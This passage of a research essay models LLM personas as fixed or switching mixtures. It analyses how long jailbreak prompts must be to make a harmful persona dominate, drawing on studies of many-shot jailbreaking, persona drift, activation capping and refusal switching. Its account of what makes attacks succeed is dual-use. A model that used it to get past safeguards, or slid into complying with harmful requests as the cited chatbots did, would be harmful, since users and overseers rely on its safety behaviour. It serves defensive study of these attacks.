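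If the persona can switch, a single adversarial sentence makes the bad persona more likely than not. The aligning sentences can't push the bad persona's weight below λ = 0.001, a log odds of −6.9, so about 137 of the 144 units of log odds no longer count. That one sentence raises the log odds to 1.1, which gives a 75% chance that the bad persona wrote it. The bad persona then has a one-in-five chance of switching back before the next sentence, so the chance that it writes that sentence is 60%.

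The damage is also shallower. The bad state can never take over completely, so the expected score can't fall below

(1 − μ) · bad + μ · good = 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.46

If μ were above 0.47, no prompt of any length could bring the average below zero.

If μ = 0, the ceiling disappears and a stronger version of Theorem 1 holds. Whatever came before the attack, the odds on the bad state are at least λ/(1 − λ) when it begins. With no way back, the switching step can only raise those odds. After k sentences that carry kβ units of evidence in total, the weight left to the good persona is therefore less than

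((1 − λ)/λ) · e^(−kβ)

This is the bound from the proof of Theorem 1 with λ in place of α. The required length becomes (1/β)(log 1/λ + log 1/ε + log 4), which is two sentences for β = 8 and ε = 0.1 and no longer depends on the length of the prefix. Even reducing α to exactly 0 would not help, because a persona that starts out good can still turn bad. Lowering λ helps only a little, as lowering α did, because a rate 100 times smaller adds 4.6 units to the attacker's deficit, which less than one more sentence can make up.

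The prefix can even help the attacker slightly. Without it, the bad state starts with weight e⁻²⁴, far below λ, and the first adversarial sentence is mostly wasted. Any opening sentence, however well behaved, gives the persona a chance to change, which raises the bad state's weight to about λ. In this example, an attack needs two sentences to make the bad state more likely than not without a prefix, and one with it. This effect comes from choosing α much smaller than λ, but it shows how little the opening weights matter.

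This follows from a general result about hidden Markov models. *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) explains that, under suitable conditions on the switching probabilities, the beliefs of two observers who start with different views of the hidden state converge exponentially fast as they read the same observations. In an example with three states, about the last 40 observations were enough to determine the belief to within a small error, regardless of the starting belief. In the two-state model, α and the developer's prefix are both part of the starting belief.

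Forgetting also helps the defender if μ is above zero. Suppose the attacker adds 40 adversarial sentences after the same prefix. In the fixed mixture, the log odds reach 176, and it takes 15 aligning sentences to bring them back below zero. In the switching model with μ = 0.2, the log odds carried into the next sentence never exceed log 4, or 1.4, so a single aligning sentence cuts the weight of the bad state from 80% to 0.1%. The April 2023 draft of BEB concludes that a short friendly message can't undo a long attack, but that doesn't hold in this case. With λ = 0.001 and μ = 0, recovery takes 27 aligning sentences, more than in the fixed mixture, because the attack's evidence adds up in full while most of the prefix's evidence has been lost.

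The same change applies to conversations. In Theorem 3, the user had to cancel everything the chatbot's replies had contributed. If the persona can switch, polite replies can't lower the log odds carried forward below −6.9, so each hostile message starts at −6.9 or higher, however many refusals came before it.

Best-of-n sampling is a much stronger defense when the persona can change mid-conversation. With a fixed persona, an attacker needs only log n more units of evidence to offset n candidates (Theorem 4). With a changing persona and μ = 0.2, each candidate for the next sentence has at least a 20% chance of coming from the good persona. The chance that 20 candidates all come from the bad persona is therefore at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, however long the attack is.

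The ceiling also limits how long the bad behaviour lasts. Once an attack has raised the probability of the bad persona to its ceiling, the chance that the next ten sentences all come from that persona is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. In a fixed mixture it would be close to 100%. This limit helps if the harm requires a long, complete answer, but it is weak protection against someone who can regenerate the reply, because twenty attempts would produce at least one unbroken bad answer about 90% of the time.

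All these results treat λ and μ as constants, but a real network's switching rates would surely depend on the text. The villain who reforms when forgiven has μ near 1 after an act of mercy and near 0 otherwise. The router that Marks and colleagues describe would be a λ that jumps when a certain subject comes up. The floor and ceiling still hold for rates that vary, but only with the lowest λ and the lowest μ that any text can produce. If an attacker can write a scene in which the villain has no reason ever to relent, μ drops to zero and there is no longer a ceiling. The two-state model also leaves out the possibility that a developer's prefix helps by lowering λ for the rest of the conversation instead of by supplying evidence.

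### Turning bad without an attacker

The martingale argument against an inevitable collapse relied on a fixed mixture keeping the average weight of its bad component constant as it writes. With switching, reading a self-generated sentence still leaves the average weight unchanged, but the step between sentences shifts it. If p̄ₙ is the average weight after n such steps, then

p̄ₙ₊₁ = λ + (1 − λ − μ)p̄ₙ

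If a persona is certainly good at the start and cannot turn back after turning bad (μ = 0), the chance that it has turned bad after n steps is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. If μ is above zero, the share of conversations in the bad state levels off at λ/(λ + μ). The table uses λ = 0.01.

| Steps | Share in the bad state, μ = 0 | Share in the bad state, μ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.0% |
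| 50 | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 20.0% |

Nardo's conclusion follows if a persona turns bad at a constant rate, as one commenter suggested, and can never turn back. If it can turn back at a rate of μ = 0.04 per sentence, every conversation still turns bad at some point if it goes on long enough. But bad spells last 25 sentences on average and good ones 100, so the persona is bad for 20% of sentences in the long run. *Drift No More?* (2025) has a similar mechanism in a different setting, modeling drift over many turns as a quantity that a restoring force can pull back towards a finite level.

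Even if a character that turns bad can never turn good again, collapse is certain only if λ doesn't shrink too quickly. If λₜ is the chance of turning at step t, the chance of never turning is the product of all the factors (1 − λₜ). When every λₜ is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the λₜ have a finite sum. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, their sum is infinite and every character eventually turns. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, the product tends to one half, so half the characters stay good forever. λ could plausibly shrink in this way, because a network's predictions after a thousand pages of steady behaviour should favour more of it.

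### A reveal or a change of heart?

The one-way case turns out to be a fixed mixture after all, with a different list of components. Suppose μ = 0 and the persona can turn before any sentence, including the first. The chance that it turns just before sentence k is λ(1 − λ)^(k−1). For each k, imagine a character who behaves well for k − 1 sentences and badly from sentence k onwards. The probability of a text of n sentences is then

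P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ λ(1 − λ)^(k−1) · P₊(x₁)…P₊(xₖ₋₁) · P₋(xₖ)…P₋(xₙ) + (1 − λ)ⁿ · P₊(x₁)…P₊(xₙ)

where k runs from 1 to n. The last term covers everyone who hasn't turned yet. Statisticians who study how to detect a sudden change use this decomposition as a matter of course. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out, the odds that the change has already happened are the sum divided by the last term.

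In this form, the turning time k is a fixed latent variable, drawn once. The character is like a waluigi who always meant to reveal himself at sentence k, whereas in the original form the character was sincere until something changed. Both forms give every text the same probability, so no number of transcripts can distinguish a reveal from a change. The probability that the character has not turned within n sentences, (1 − λ)ⁿ, goes to zero as n grows, so this mixture puts no weight on a character who never turns.

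Conversely, a fixed mixture can look like a changing persona whose λ shrinks quickly. In the example with the letters A and B, the chance that the next letter would be the first B fell from 25% to 17%, 10% and so on as the A's continued. Suppose a single persona replaces that mixture. It starts out writing only A's, and before each letter it has exactly those chances of changing. When it changes, it writes a B, and afterwards it mixes the two letters evenly. This persona produces every text with the same probability as the mixture does, and in both cases half of the texts never contain a B.

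Nardo and the critics therefore differ in how much weight they give to characters who never turn. If these characters get no weight, collapse is certain under either description. If they get half the weight, as in the example with the letters, half of all conversations stay good. The formulas for change detection cover this case because they allow any distribution for the turning time, including one with some probability that the change never comes.

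Training could still have different effects under the two descriptions. Suppose developers train a chatbot on conversations of 100 sentences in which the Assistant always behaves well. If the network represents sleepers with separate weights, this training removes the sleepers due to turn within 100 sentences and does not affect the rest, so the rate of turning from sentence 101 onwards is as high as before. If the network represents one character with a single rate λ, the same training lowers λ at every point in the conversation. Testing the trained model on much longer conversations would show which had happened.

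Looking inside the network for the sleeper's date would probably not help. To predict well, a network needs to track only what bears on future text, and in both descriptions that is the single number p. Networks can track more than what they need to predict the next token. In a second experiment by Shai and colleagues, the hidden process had 36 possible belief states, many of which predicted the same next token. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). But the sleeper and the changeable character predict the same text however far ahead the network looks, so it has no need to represent them differently.

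### Can a network track a turning point?

Real networks might not do this calculation. The most direct evidence that they can comes from Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*. They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 input-label pairs. One linear rule generated the labels up to a random point between the 10th and 20th pairs, and another generated the rest. In 5,000 test sequences, the rule changed after the 12th pair. A network that had information only about the range of possible change points made almost the same errors as an ideal calculation that averages over all of them, weighting each by how well it fits the data so far.

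Networks given the exact turning point in advance also had lower errors, even before the rule changed, because the others were already hedging against a change. A network that gives a persona some chance of turning would similarly have to hedge on every good sentence it writes, and the floor λ in the two-state model is this hedge.

In one variation, Dudley and colleagues made the second rule nearly the exact reverse of the first and told the network when the change would come. The trained network used what it had learned before the change to predict the reversed rule. Forgetting which persona is writing is therefore different from forgetting what the personas are like. A long description of a luigi may stop keeping the luigi in place but still help the network predict what its opposite, the waluigi, would write.

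Dudley and colleagues also proved that some transformer can approximate the ideal average to any accuracy, with a fixed number of layers for each accuracy. The number of attention heads, which fetch information from earlier text, grows with the number of possible turning points. The proof shows that suitable networks exist, and the experiments show that training can find them for short sequences and linear rules, but neither involved language or characters.

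Someone monitoring a chatbot can use the change model to calculate p after each sentence and raise an alarm when p passes a threshold. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Shiryaev proved that no other rule has a shorter average delay at the same rate of false alarms, if the turning time follows the distribution above. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a case with a 1% chance of change at each step and 0.5 units of evidence per observation. With about one false alarm in 1,800 runs, the alarm came on average 19 observations after the change. By contrast, after 100 good observations of the same strength, a monitor that assumed a fixed persona would need about 100 bad ones to get back to its starting odds.

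### Where the predictions differ

Measurements of prompts and long conversations can test several of these differences, but some have other explanations. A short context window also makes recent text count for more, as it did for the waluigi that lasted longer than the window. A fixed mixture can also reach a ceiling if its good component contains actors who talk like villains. The clearest evidence for switching would be finding both that sentence order matters and that a little good text is enough for recovery, well within the context window.

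| | Fixed mixture (λ = μ = 0) | One-way switching (λ > 0, μ = 0) | Two-way switching (λ > 0, μ > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of evidence | Makes no difference | Good text loses most of its force if bad text follows it | Recent text outweighs earlier text of either kind |
| Recovery after a long attack | Takes about as much opposing evidence as the attack supplied, less any initial deficit | Takes nearly as much evidence as the attack supplied, even after a long aligning prefix | Takes a sentence or two |
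| Ceiling on the bad state's weight | None | None | 1 − μ |
| Floor under the bad state's weight | None | λ | λ |
| Effect of a longer aligning prefix | The attack must grow in proportion | No effect after the first sentence or so | No effect after the first sentence or so |
| Effect of a longer attack | The score goes all the way to that of the bad persona | The score goes all the way to that of the bad persona | The score stops at (1 − μ) · bad + μ · good |
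| Effect of a longer conversation with no attacker | The average weight of the bad persona stays at α | The average weight rises to 100%, unless λ shrinks quickly | The average weight levels off at λ/(λ + μ) |

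## Does evidence in the prompt add up as a fixed mixture predicts?

If a fixed mixture is the right model, doubling the number of independent examples of an unwanted persona should double the evidence for that persona. Researchers can test this by filling a prompt with such examples, called shots, and measuring how the model answers the next question.

### A power law where the mixture predicts a cliff

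Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models still refused after a handful of these exchanges, but larger numbers, up to 256, overrode the refusals.

Surprise, measured as the negative logarithm of the unwanted answer's probability, fell as a power law in the number of shots. Each doubling of the shots cut it by about the same factor. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B.

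A two-component mixture predicts a different curve from a power law. With the values from the worked example for Theorem 1 (log 1/α = 24 and β = 8) and a bad persona that always gives the unwanted answer, the surprise starts at 24 and falls to 16, 8, 0.7 and 0.0003 after one, two, three and four examples. The model then has almost nothing left to learn, whereas under a power law it is still learning after hundreds of examples.

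Other parts of the result fit the mixture better. Fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts only delayed the jailbreak, as a lower prior weight would. But Anthropic also found similar power laws on harmless tasks, so the slow decline seems to be a general feature of how models learn from a prompt.

### A scaling law built from Bayes' rule

Arora and colleagues worked out the curve that an ideal Bayesian reader would produce. Let w be the prior weight of the behaviour that the examples show. Let q be the probability of each example under that behaviour, and r its probability under everything else. After n examples, the probability of the next one is

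p(n) = [w·q^(Kn+1) + (1 − w)·r^(Kn+1)] / [w·q^(Kn) + (1 − w)·r^(Kn)]

The learning efficiency K is the number of full Bayesian updates that one example provides. It allows for examples that contain many tokens or little information. The formula treats all examples as identical, which keeps it simple but rules out any interaction between them.

In log odds, the same law is a straight line:

log odds = log(w/(1 − w)) + n·K·log(q/r)

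The product K·log(q/r) corresponds to β in BEB. If w = 0.001, q = 0.9, r = 0.3 and K = 1, each example adds 1.1 units, and the seventh makes the behaviour more likely than not. If K = 0.5, this takes 13 examples. As the number of examples grows, p(n) approaches q.

To see how fine-tuning changes these numbers, Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on text from five artificial sources, each a hidden Markov model. They then fine-tuned the networks on one source, which suppressed the other four. Light fine-tuning moved the prior sharply towards the favoured source but left the networks' knowledge of the others largely intact, so examples in the prompt could bring back a suppressed source. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped having this effect.

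Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed the probabilities inside every source, including the favoured one, and all the scaling laws fitted worse as this training went on. Reweighting therefore describes light fine-tuning well, but some methods also alter the components.

The comparison of the two Llama 3.1 models described earlier fits the lighter case, since tuning lowered only the prior weight of unsafe behaviour.

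How strongly this supports a Bayesian mixture depends on how well other laws fit the data. On the artificial sources, the Bayesian law best predicted a whole curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for a power law. On seven real chatbots with 1 to 405 billion parameters, however, four laws all had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The law with the lowest error was one in which log odds grow with the logarithm of n instead of n itself. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

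### The belief-dynamics study

The March 2026 version of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, drops the straight line. Its formula for the log odds of a persona is

log odds = k·m + c + g·N^(1−d)

Here N is the number of shots and c is the log odds before any example appears. The strength of the evidence is g, and the discount exponent d determines how far the evidence falls short of adding up in full. If d = 0, the formula reduces to the fixed mixture. In the remaining term, m is the steering strength and k is the effect per unit of steering.

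The experiments used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set built around one persona. The personas covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer. The prompts contained up to 128 answered questions, written as exchanges between a user and the Assistant, and all the answers matched the persona.

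Bigelow and colleagues tested three chatbots with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each combination of shot count and steering strength, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the formula's four numbers to 725 of these averages for each model and persona.

The predictions were accurate. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities for Llama averaged 0.98 across the five personas. The formula also predicts the crossover point, the number of shots at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

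N* = (−(k·m + c)/g)^(1/(1−d))

The correlation for this was 0.97. Qwen's correlations were 0.98 for behaviour and 0.91 for the crossover, and Gemma's were 0.97 for both. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 0.98 for behaviour, though it adopted the personas after only a few examples.

If c = −4, g = 1 and d = 0.5, the crossover without steering comes at 4², or 16 examples. Steering that subtracts 2 units of log odds moves it to 36, and steering that adds 2 moves it to 4. This pattern broke down when the steering was too strong, and the answers then drifted towards an even split between "yes" and "no", even after long prompts.

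The high correlations support the additive form, in which steering shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains. They are weaker evidence about how the log odds grow with the number of examples, N, because each fit left out some steering strengths but included every value of N. The correlations therefore don't test the formula on prompts longer than those used to fit it.

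Probabilities are also not very informative once they are close to 100%. The table compares three growth laws that agree at 4 and 16 examples. In the first, the log odds rise by one unit for every six examples. In the other two, the log odds after N examples are √N − 4 and log₂N − 4.

| Examples | Default answer's probability, linear growth | Square-root growth (d = 0.5) | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
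| 1 | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 256 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Surprise follows a power law if evidence grows logarithmically, but eventually falls faster than any power if evidence grows as a square root. Bigelow and colleagues derive their discount by assuming that surprise follows a power law and adding it up over the examples, but their formula doesn't reproduce that assumption. So d is better understood as a number that fits the data over this range than as a consequence of the power law.

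### What a discount does to the length of an attack

If d = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. The BEB proof survives this kind of fading, as Wolf and colleagues showed. With the same exponent d, n sentences supply at least βn^(1−d) units in total, and the prompt length in Theorem 1 becomes

n = [(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)/β]^(1/(1−d))

With a discount, the guaranteed length no longer grows linearly with the logarithm of 1/α. In the worked example, making the bad component another 26 billion times rarer meant the attacker needed three more sentences without a discount, but with d = 0.5 the guaranteed length rises from 12 sentences to 42. The discount also increases the effect of weaker evidence per sentence. If β falls from 8 to 2, the length rises from 4 sentences to 14 without a discount, and from 12 to 192 with d = 0.5.

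With a heavier discount, such as d = 0.9, the original example would need about a quarter of a million sentences, so a limit on prompt length would be a real defence.

### Why evidence might fade

A fixed mixture does not require examples to be independent. Somebody who agrees with one callous statement is likely to agree with a similar one, so the second agreement provides less evidence about them than the first. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) includes this effect in a mixture of a safe and a harmful mode by adding a term that reduces the total evidence when examples resemble one another. The questionnaires, with up to 128 statements about a single trait, would contain many similar statements.

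Averaging over sequences can also produce an apparent discount. Suppose half the sequences of examples add 1 unit of log odds per example and half add 0.2, all starting from −4. After ten examples, the average probability of the persona's answer is 56%, which corresponds to log odds of 0.2. After twenty it is 75%, or 1.1. The first ten examples seem to add 4.2 units and the next ten only 0.9, although every example within a sequence adds the same amount. Since Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 sequences, part of their d could come from averaging.

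A mixture with many components gives power laws without any discount. Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of coin flips, each generated by one coin from a bag of coins with evenly spaced biases. With only a few coins in the bag, an ideal reader's excess surprise (the part that comes from not knowing which coin it is) falls exponentially. As the number of coins grows, the excess surprise after ℓ flips approaches 1/(2ℓ), a power law with exponent 1. The trained networks followed the predicted curves closely.

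The bag of coins can be small. The number of flips needed to tell neighbouring coins apart is very roughly the square of the number of coins, so about 20 coins can sustain the power law for some 400 flips. If a network represents 20 degrees of compliance instead of two personas, a fixed mixture predicts a power law over hundreds of shots. Riechers and colleagues add that the nested structure of grammar also produces power laws, without any hidden author.

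The exponent of the power law is more informative than the fact that the decline follows one. A mixture gives any text at least α times the probability that its bad component gives it, so the mixture's total surprise over a whole prompt can exceed the bad component's by at most log 1/α, or 24 units in the worked example. An excess of 1/(2N) at the Nth example adds up to only about 3 units over 256 examples. An excess of 2/√N would pass 24 units after about 45 examples, so a decline that slow couldn't continue for hundreds of examples if a component with that prior fitted them.

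A persona that can change also produces a power law. Suppose a model starts by treating every rate of switching from the bad persona to the good one as equally likely. After N examples without a switch, the estimated chance of a switch at the next example is 1/(N + 2). If the good persona would almost never give the bad answer, the surprise at that answer is also about 1/(N + 2). The surprise keeps falling because each example without a switch lowers the estimated switching rate.

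### What happens when the examples disagree

In these experiments all the examples point the same way, which hides a difference between the explanations. Suppose that 16 examples of good behaviour come first and 16 equally strong examples of bad behaviour follow. In a fixed mixture with independent examples, they cancel. They also cancel under the discount that Bigelow and colleagues derive, because it multiplies the difference between the two counts. If the discount depends on position instead, with d = 0.5, the good examples supply √16 = 4 units and the bad ones supply √32 − √16, or about 1.7, so the earlier examples count for more. If the persona can change, the later examples count for more.

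*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) comes closest to this test. Its defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the end of the prompt. This made attacks on several chatbots much less successful, and the chatbots stayed largely as useful as before. One late example thus outweighed many earlier ones, as we would expect if the persona could change.

A fixed mixture can explain the result only if the safe example is very strong evidence. With square-root growth from −4, as in the table, 128 bad examples bring the log odds to 7.3. One safe example would have to be about 1,500 times more likely under the Assistant than under the bad persona to cancel that. That ratio is plausible for a refusal, since a persona that complies with everything would almost never refuse. With linear growth, the ratio would have to be about 130 million. Moving the safe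 example to the start of the prompt would distinguish the two explanations, because its position shouldn't matter in a fixed mixture.

The paper explains the attack without personas. In its account, the examples gradually move the network's internal representation of the request away from the region associated with refusing, a process that resembles a small amount of fine-tuning.

### The martingale test

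Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a more basic consequence of a fixed latent. For example, a model might see 50 coin flips and estimate the probability that the next is heads, then generate more flips and estimate it again. If the coin's bias is fixed, the generated flips contain no new information about it. The model's average estimate over many runs should therefore stay the same, just as the waluigi's average weight did in text generated by a mixture.

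Falck and colleagues ran this test on six models, all from 2023 or earlier. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of an ideal Bayesian reader, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, they left that range more often. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written as text.

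They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank with more flips. In Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule predicts. These models therefore discounted evidence in a task without personas, which suggests that some of the discount in the questionnaires may also come from the way these networks learn.

The failures on longer sequences look like what a changing latent would cause. In explaining why they kept most sequences short, Falck and colleagues suggest that a model may track what kind of text it is writing and have a small chance p of leaving the task at each step. This is one-way switching again, with p in place of λ. If p is 1%, the chance that the model has left the task is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100.

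But a model can also fail because it is bad at imitating coin flips, regardless of its estimate of the coin's bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on this task than the largest GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason. The test rules out an exact fixed-coin calculation in these models, but it doesn't show what they do instead.

### Questionnaires are not conversations

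If a persona can switch back from bad to good, the probability of its answer should also have a ceiling. The questionnaires show no obvious ceiling, since that probability climbs to nearly 100%. However, Bigelow and colleagues chose their datasets partly because they expected models to reach that level within 128 examples, so a persona that levelled off at 80% might have been left out.

It is also unclear how much of the result concerns personas. The same formula fitted, with a correlation of 0.96, a task in which the examples taught a model to swap the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for financial news. Nobody would call learning new labels a change of character. A model could likewise work out which answers the user wants on the questionnaire and give them, and its probabilities would look the same.

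In a conversation, the chatbot writes its own replies. The questionnaires instead supply every earlier answer, all in character, and then measure a single word. So the text never contains a refusal that would count as evidence for the Assistant, and a small shift in one answer cannot affect the next.

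## What happens to a model's persona over a long conversation?

A chatbot's earlier replies become part of its input, so a small shift in its persona can grow over a conversation. To track this, researchers need to measure repeatedly how far the chatbot has moved from the Assistant persona. One way is to take measurements inside the network.

### An axis with the Assistant at one end

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open chatbots (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and oracle. Each chatbot answered 240 questions under five descriptions of each role, which made 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether the answers were in character. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the network's internal activations over the answers that passed, which represented the role as a point in a space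 with thousands of dimensions.

They then looked for the direction along which these points spread out most. In all three chatbots, it ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Each role's position was also similar across the chatbots, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was only about 3% of the range away from the consultants' end. On each of the nine directions with the next most spread, it was at least a quarter of the range from either end.

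The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction. It is the Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the characters the chatbots fully played. Projecting a reply's activations onto the axis gives a number that is high when the network is in its Assistant-like state.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the chatbots' activations along the axis away from the Assistant, the chatbots more often claimed to be somebody else, sometimes with a birthplace and years of work experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the Assistant weakened jailbreaks that tell a chatbot to play someone who would comply. Those jailbreaks normally worked 65% to 89% of the time, while the same requests without a persona got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. In pretrained networks, pushing towards the Assistant brought out helpful human types such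 as therapists and consultants. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training builds the Assistant from characters already learned in pretraining.

The axis measures how far a persona is from the Assistant, not how bad it is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a chatbot playing the demon answers more harmful requests. Lu and colleagues tested how well position on the axis predicts harmful answers, using 2,750 opening exchanges, each followed by 440 harmful questions. The position after the opening correlated with the share of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant's end were very rarely harmful, but those far from it could be harmful or harmless. A position far from the Assistant therefore doesn't mean that the bad component P₋ of BEB has gained weight.

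### Which conversations drift, and what predicts the position

Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. Each simulated user had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each chatbot in each of four domains. In coding and writing, the chatbots mostly stayed in the Assistant's range, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three chatbots ended up much further from the Assistant, even though the simulated users weren't attempting jailbreaks.

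To find out what moves a chatbot along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per chatbot into embeddings, lists of numbers that capture a text's meaning. From the embedding of the latest message, they could predict the position of the chatbot's reply well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but could barely predict the change from its previous reply (R² of 0.10). Replies tended to be high on the axis after requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits, and low after emotional disclosures and demands that the chatbot reflect on its own nature.

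Lu and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's position depends most on the latest message, not on its earlier position. If so, that would favour a persona that can change quickly, because in a fixed mixture the whole history should matter. But their regression used only the latest message as a predictor, not the earlier position, and that message may be a proxy for everything before it.

Suppose half the conversations stay at +1 and half at −1, depending on their subject, and each reply varies around that level with a standard deviation of 0.6. Any message that reveals the subject then explains 1/(1 + 0.36), or 74%, of the variance in position and none of the change between replies. This is close to the measured pattern, even though nothing after the opening has any effect in this example. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation before it. Adding the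 previous position to the regression and comparing messages within one subject would show how much the latest message contributes by itself.

How stable a persona appears in coding conversations also depends on what one measures. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, some with thousands of steps. At various points they asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best, in a throwaway copy of the session so that the question couldn't affect the original. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully Assistant-like). The control was meaningless filler of the same length.

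On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than with the filler. A drifted model named Python as its preference, where a fresh chatbot would say that it had none. The drift often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Summarising the session to save space, which coding agents do automatically, didn't reliably remove it. Shuffled or unrelated real sessions had a similar effect, so the drift seems to come from reading real work rather than from any particular history. Naming Python is a small departure from the Assistant, and Ding and colleagues do not assume that any underlying persona has changed.

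### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold the Assistant in place. Activation capping changes the activations h in a layer by the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is a floor. If the position is above τ, nothing happens. If τ is 5 and the position has fallen to 2, the rule adds 3 along the axis and leaves every other direction alone. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, and had to apply the rule to several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

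With the best capping settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores did not fall on four tests of ability (following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence), and some settings raised a few scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so new tests might show some loss of ability. The remaining risk is large, since a chatbot that answered 80% of such prompts harmfully would still do so for about 32%. In replays of whole conversations, a capped Qwen stopped encouraging one simulated user's delusions and suggested that another, who was withdrawing from everyone, contact other people.

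In the belief-dynamics model, steering adds a constant to the log odds, which a long enough prompt can cancel. Capping makes a larger correction the further the text has pushed the model from the Assistant, so it acts like a floor under the Assistant's weight, much as a chance of switching back does in the two-way switching model. Some jailbreaks still worked under capping, so the axis doesn't capture everything that separates a safe reply from a harmful one. Attacks of increasing length would best test whether capping resists long attacks better than steering, but the jailbreak test used single persona prompts.

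### Do conversations settle, and do they leave?

The Waluigi conjecture predicts that a character will fall into a state and stay there. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such states by having chatbots debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Models debated either copies of themselves or different models. Ko and Geiping turned every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so the result reflected the reply's manner more than its subject.

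Debates between copies of the same model started close together and then separated, with each model ending in its own region. For every model, the distance to the nearest other region was greater than the spread of its own endpoints. The regions also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the runs. The recurring states are more like conversational habits than hidden malicious personas. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept commenting on the debate itself, Grok 4.1 stayed combative, and Nemotron 3 Nano agreed forcefully with its partner. Ko and Geiping also cite an earlier Anthropic finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to symbols with almost no words.

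When different models debated each other, they moved each other partway out of their usual regions. Across 17 pairings, the two endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. A partner can therefore change where a conversation ends. But no debate was given a new partner or topic after reaching its usual region, so it is still unknown whether a conversation can leave once it has settled there. Calling these regions "attractors" therefore goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

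A fixed mixture doesn't obviously predict this movement, since the average weight of each component stays constant when a model writes its own text. It is still compatible with the result, because a single character may well become more effusive as a conversation goes on. The weights can also change because each copy reads the other's replies as outside text.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, directly measured how often chatbots depart from single behaviours, though not from personas. They put series of questions to three open chatbots and recorded, for example, whether each reply was a refusal. On one set of harmful requests, the reply after a refusal was also a refusal 90% of the time, and the reply after a non-refusal was also a non-refusal 67% of the time. Read as switching rates, these figures give a 10% chance per turn of leaving refusal and a 33% chance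 of returning to it, so neither state is absorbing.

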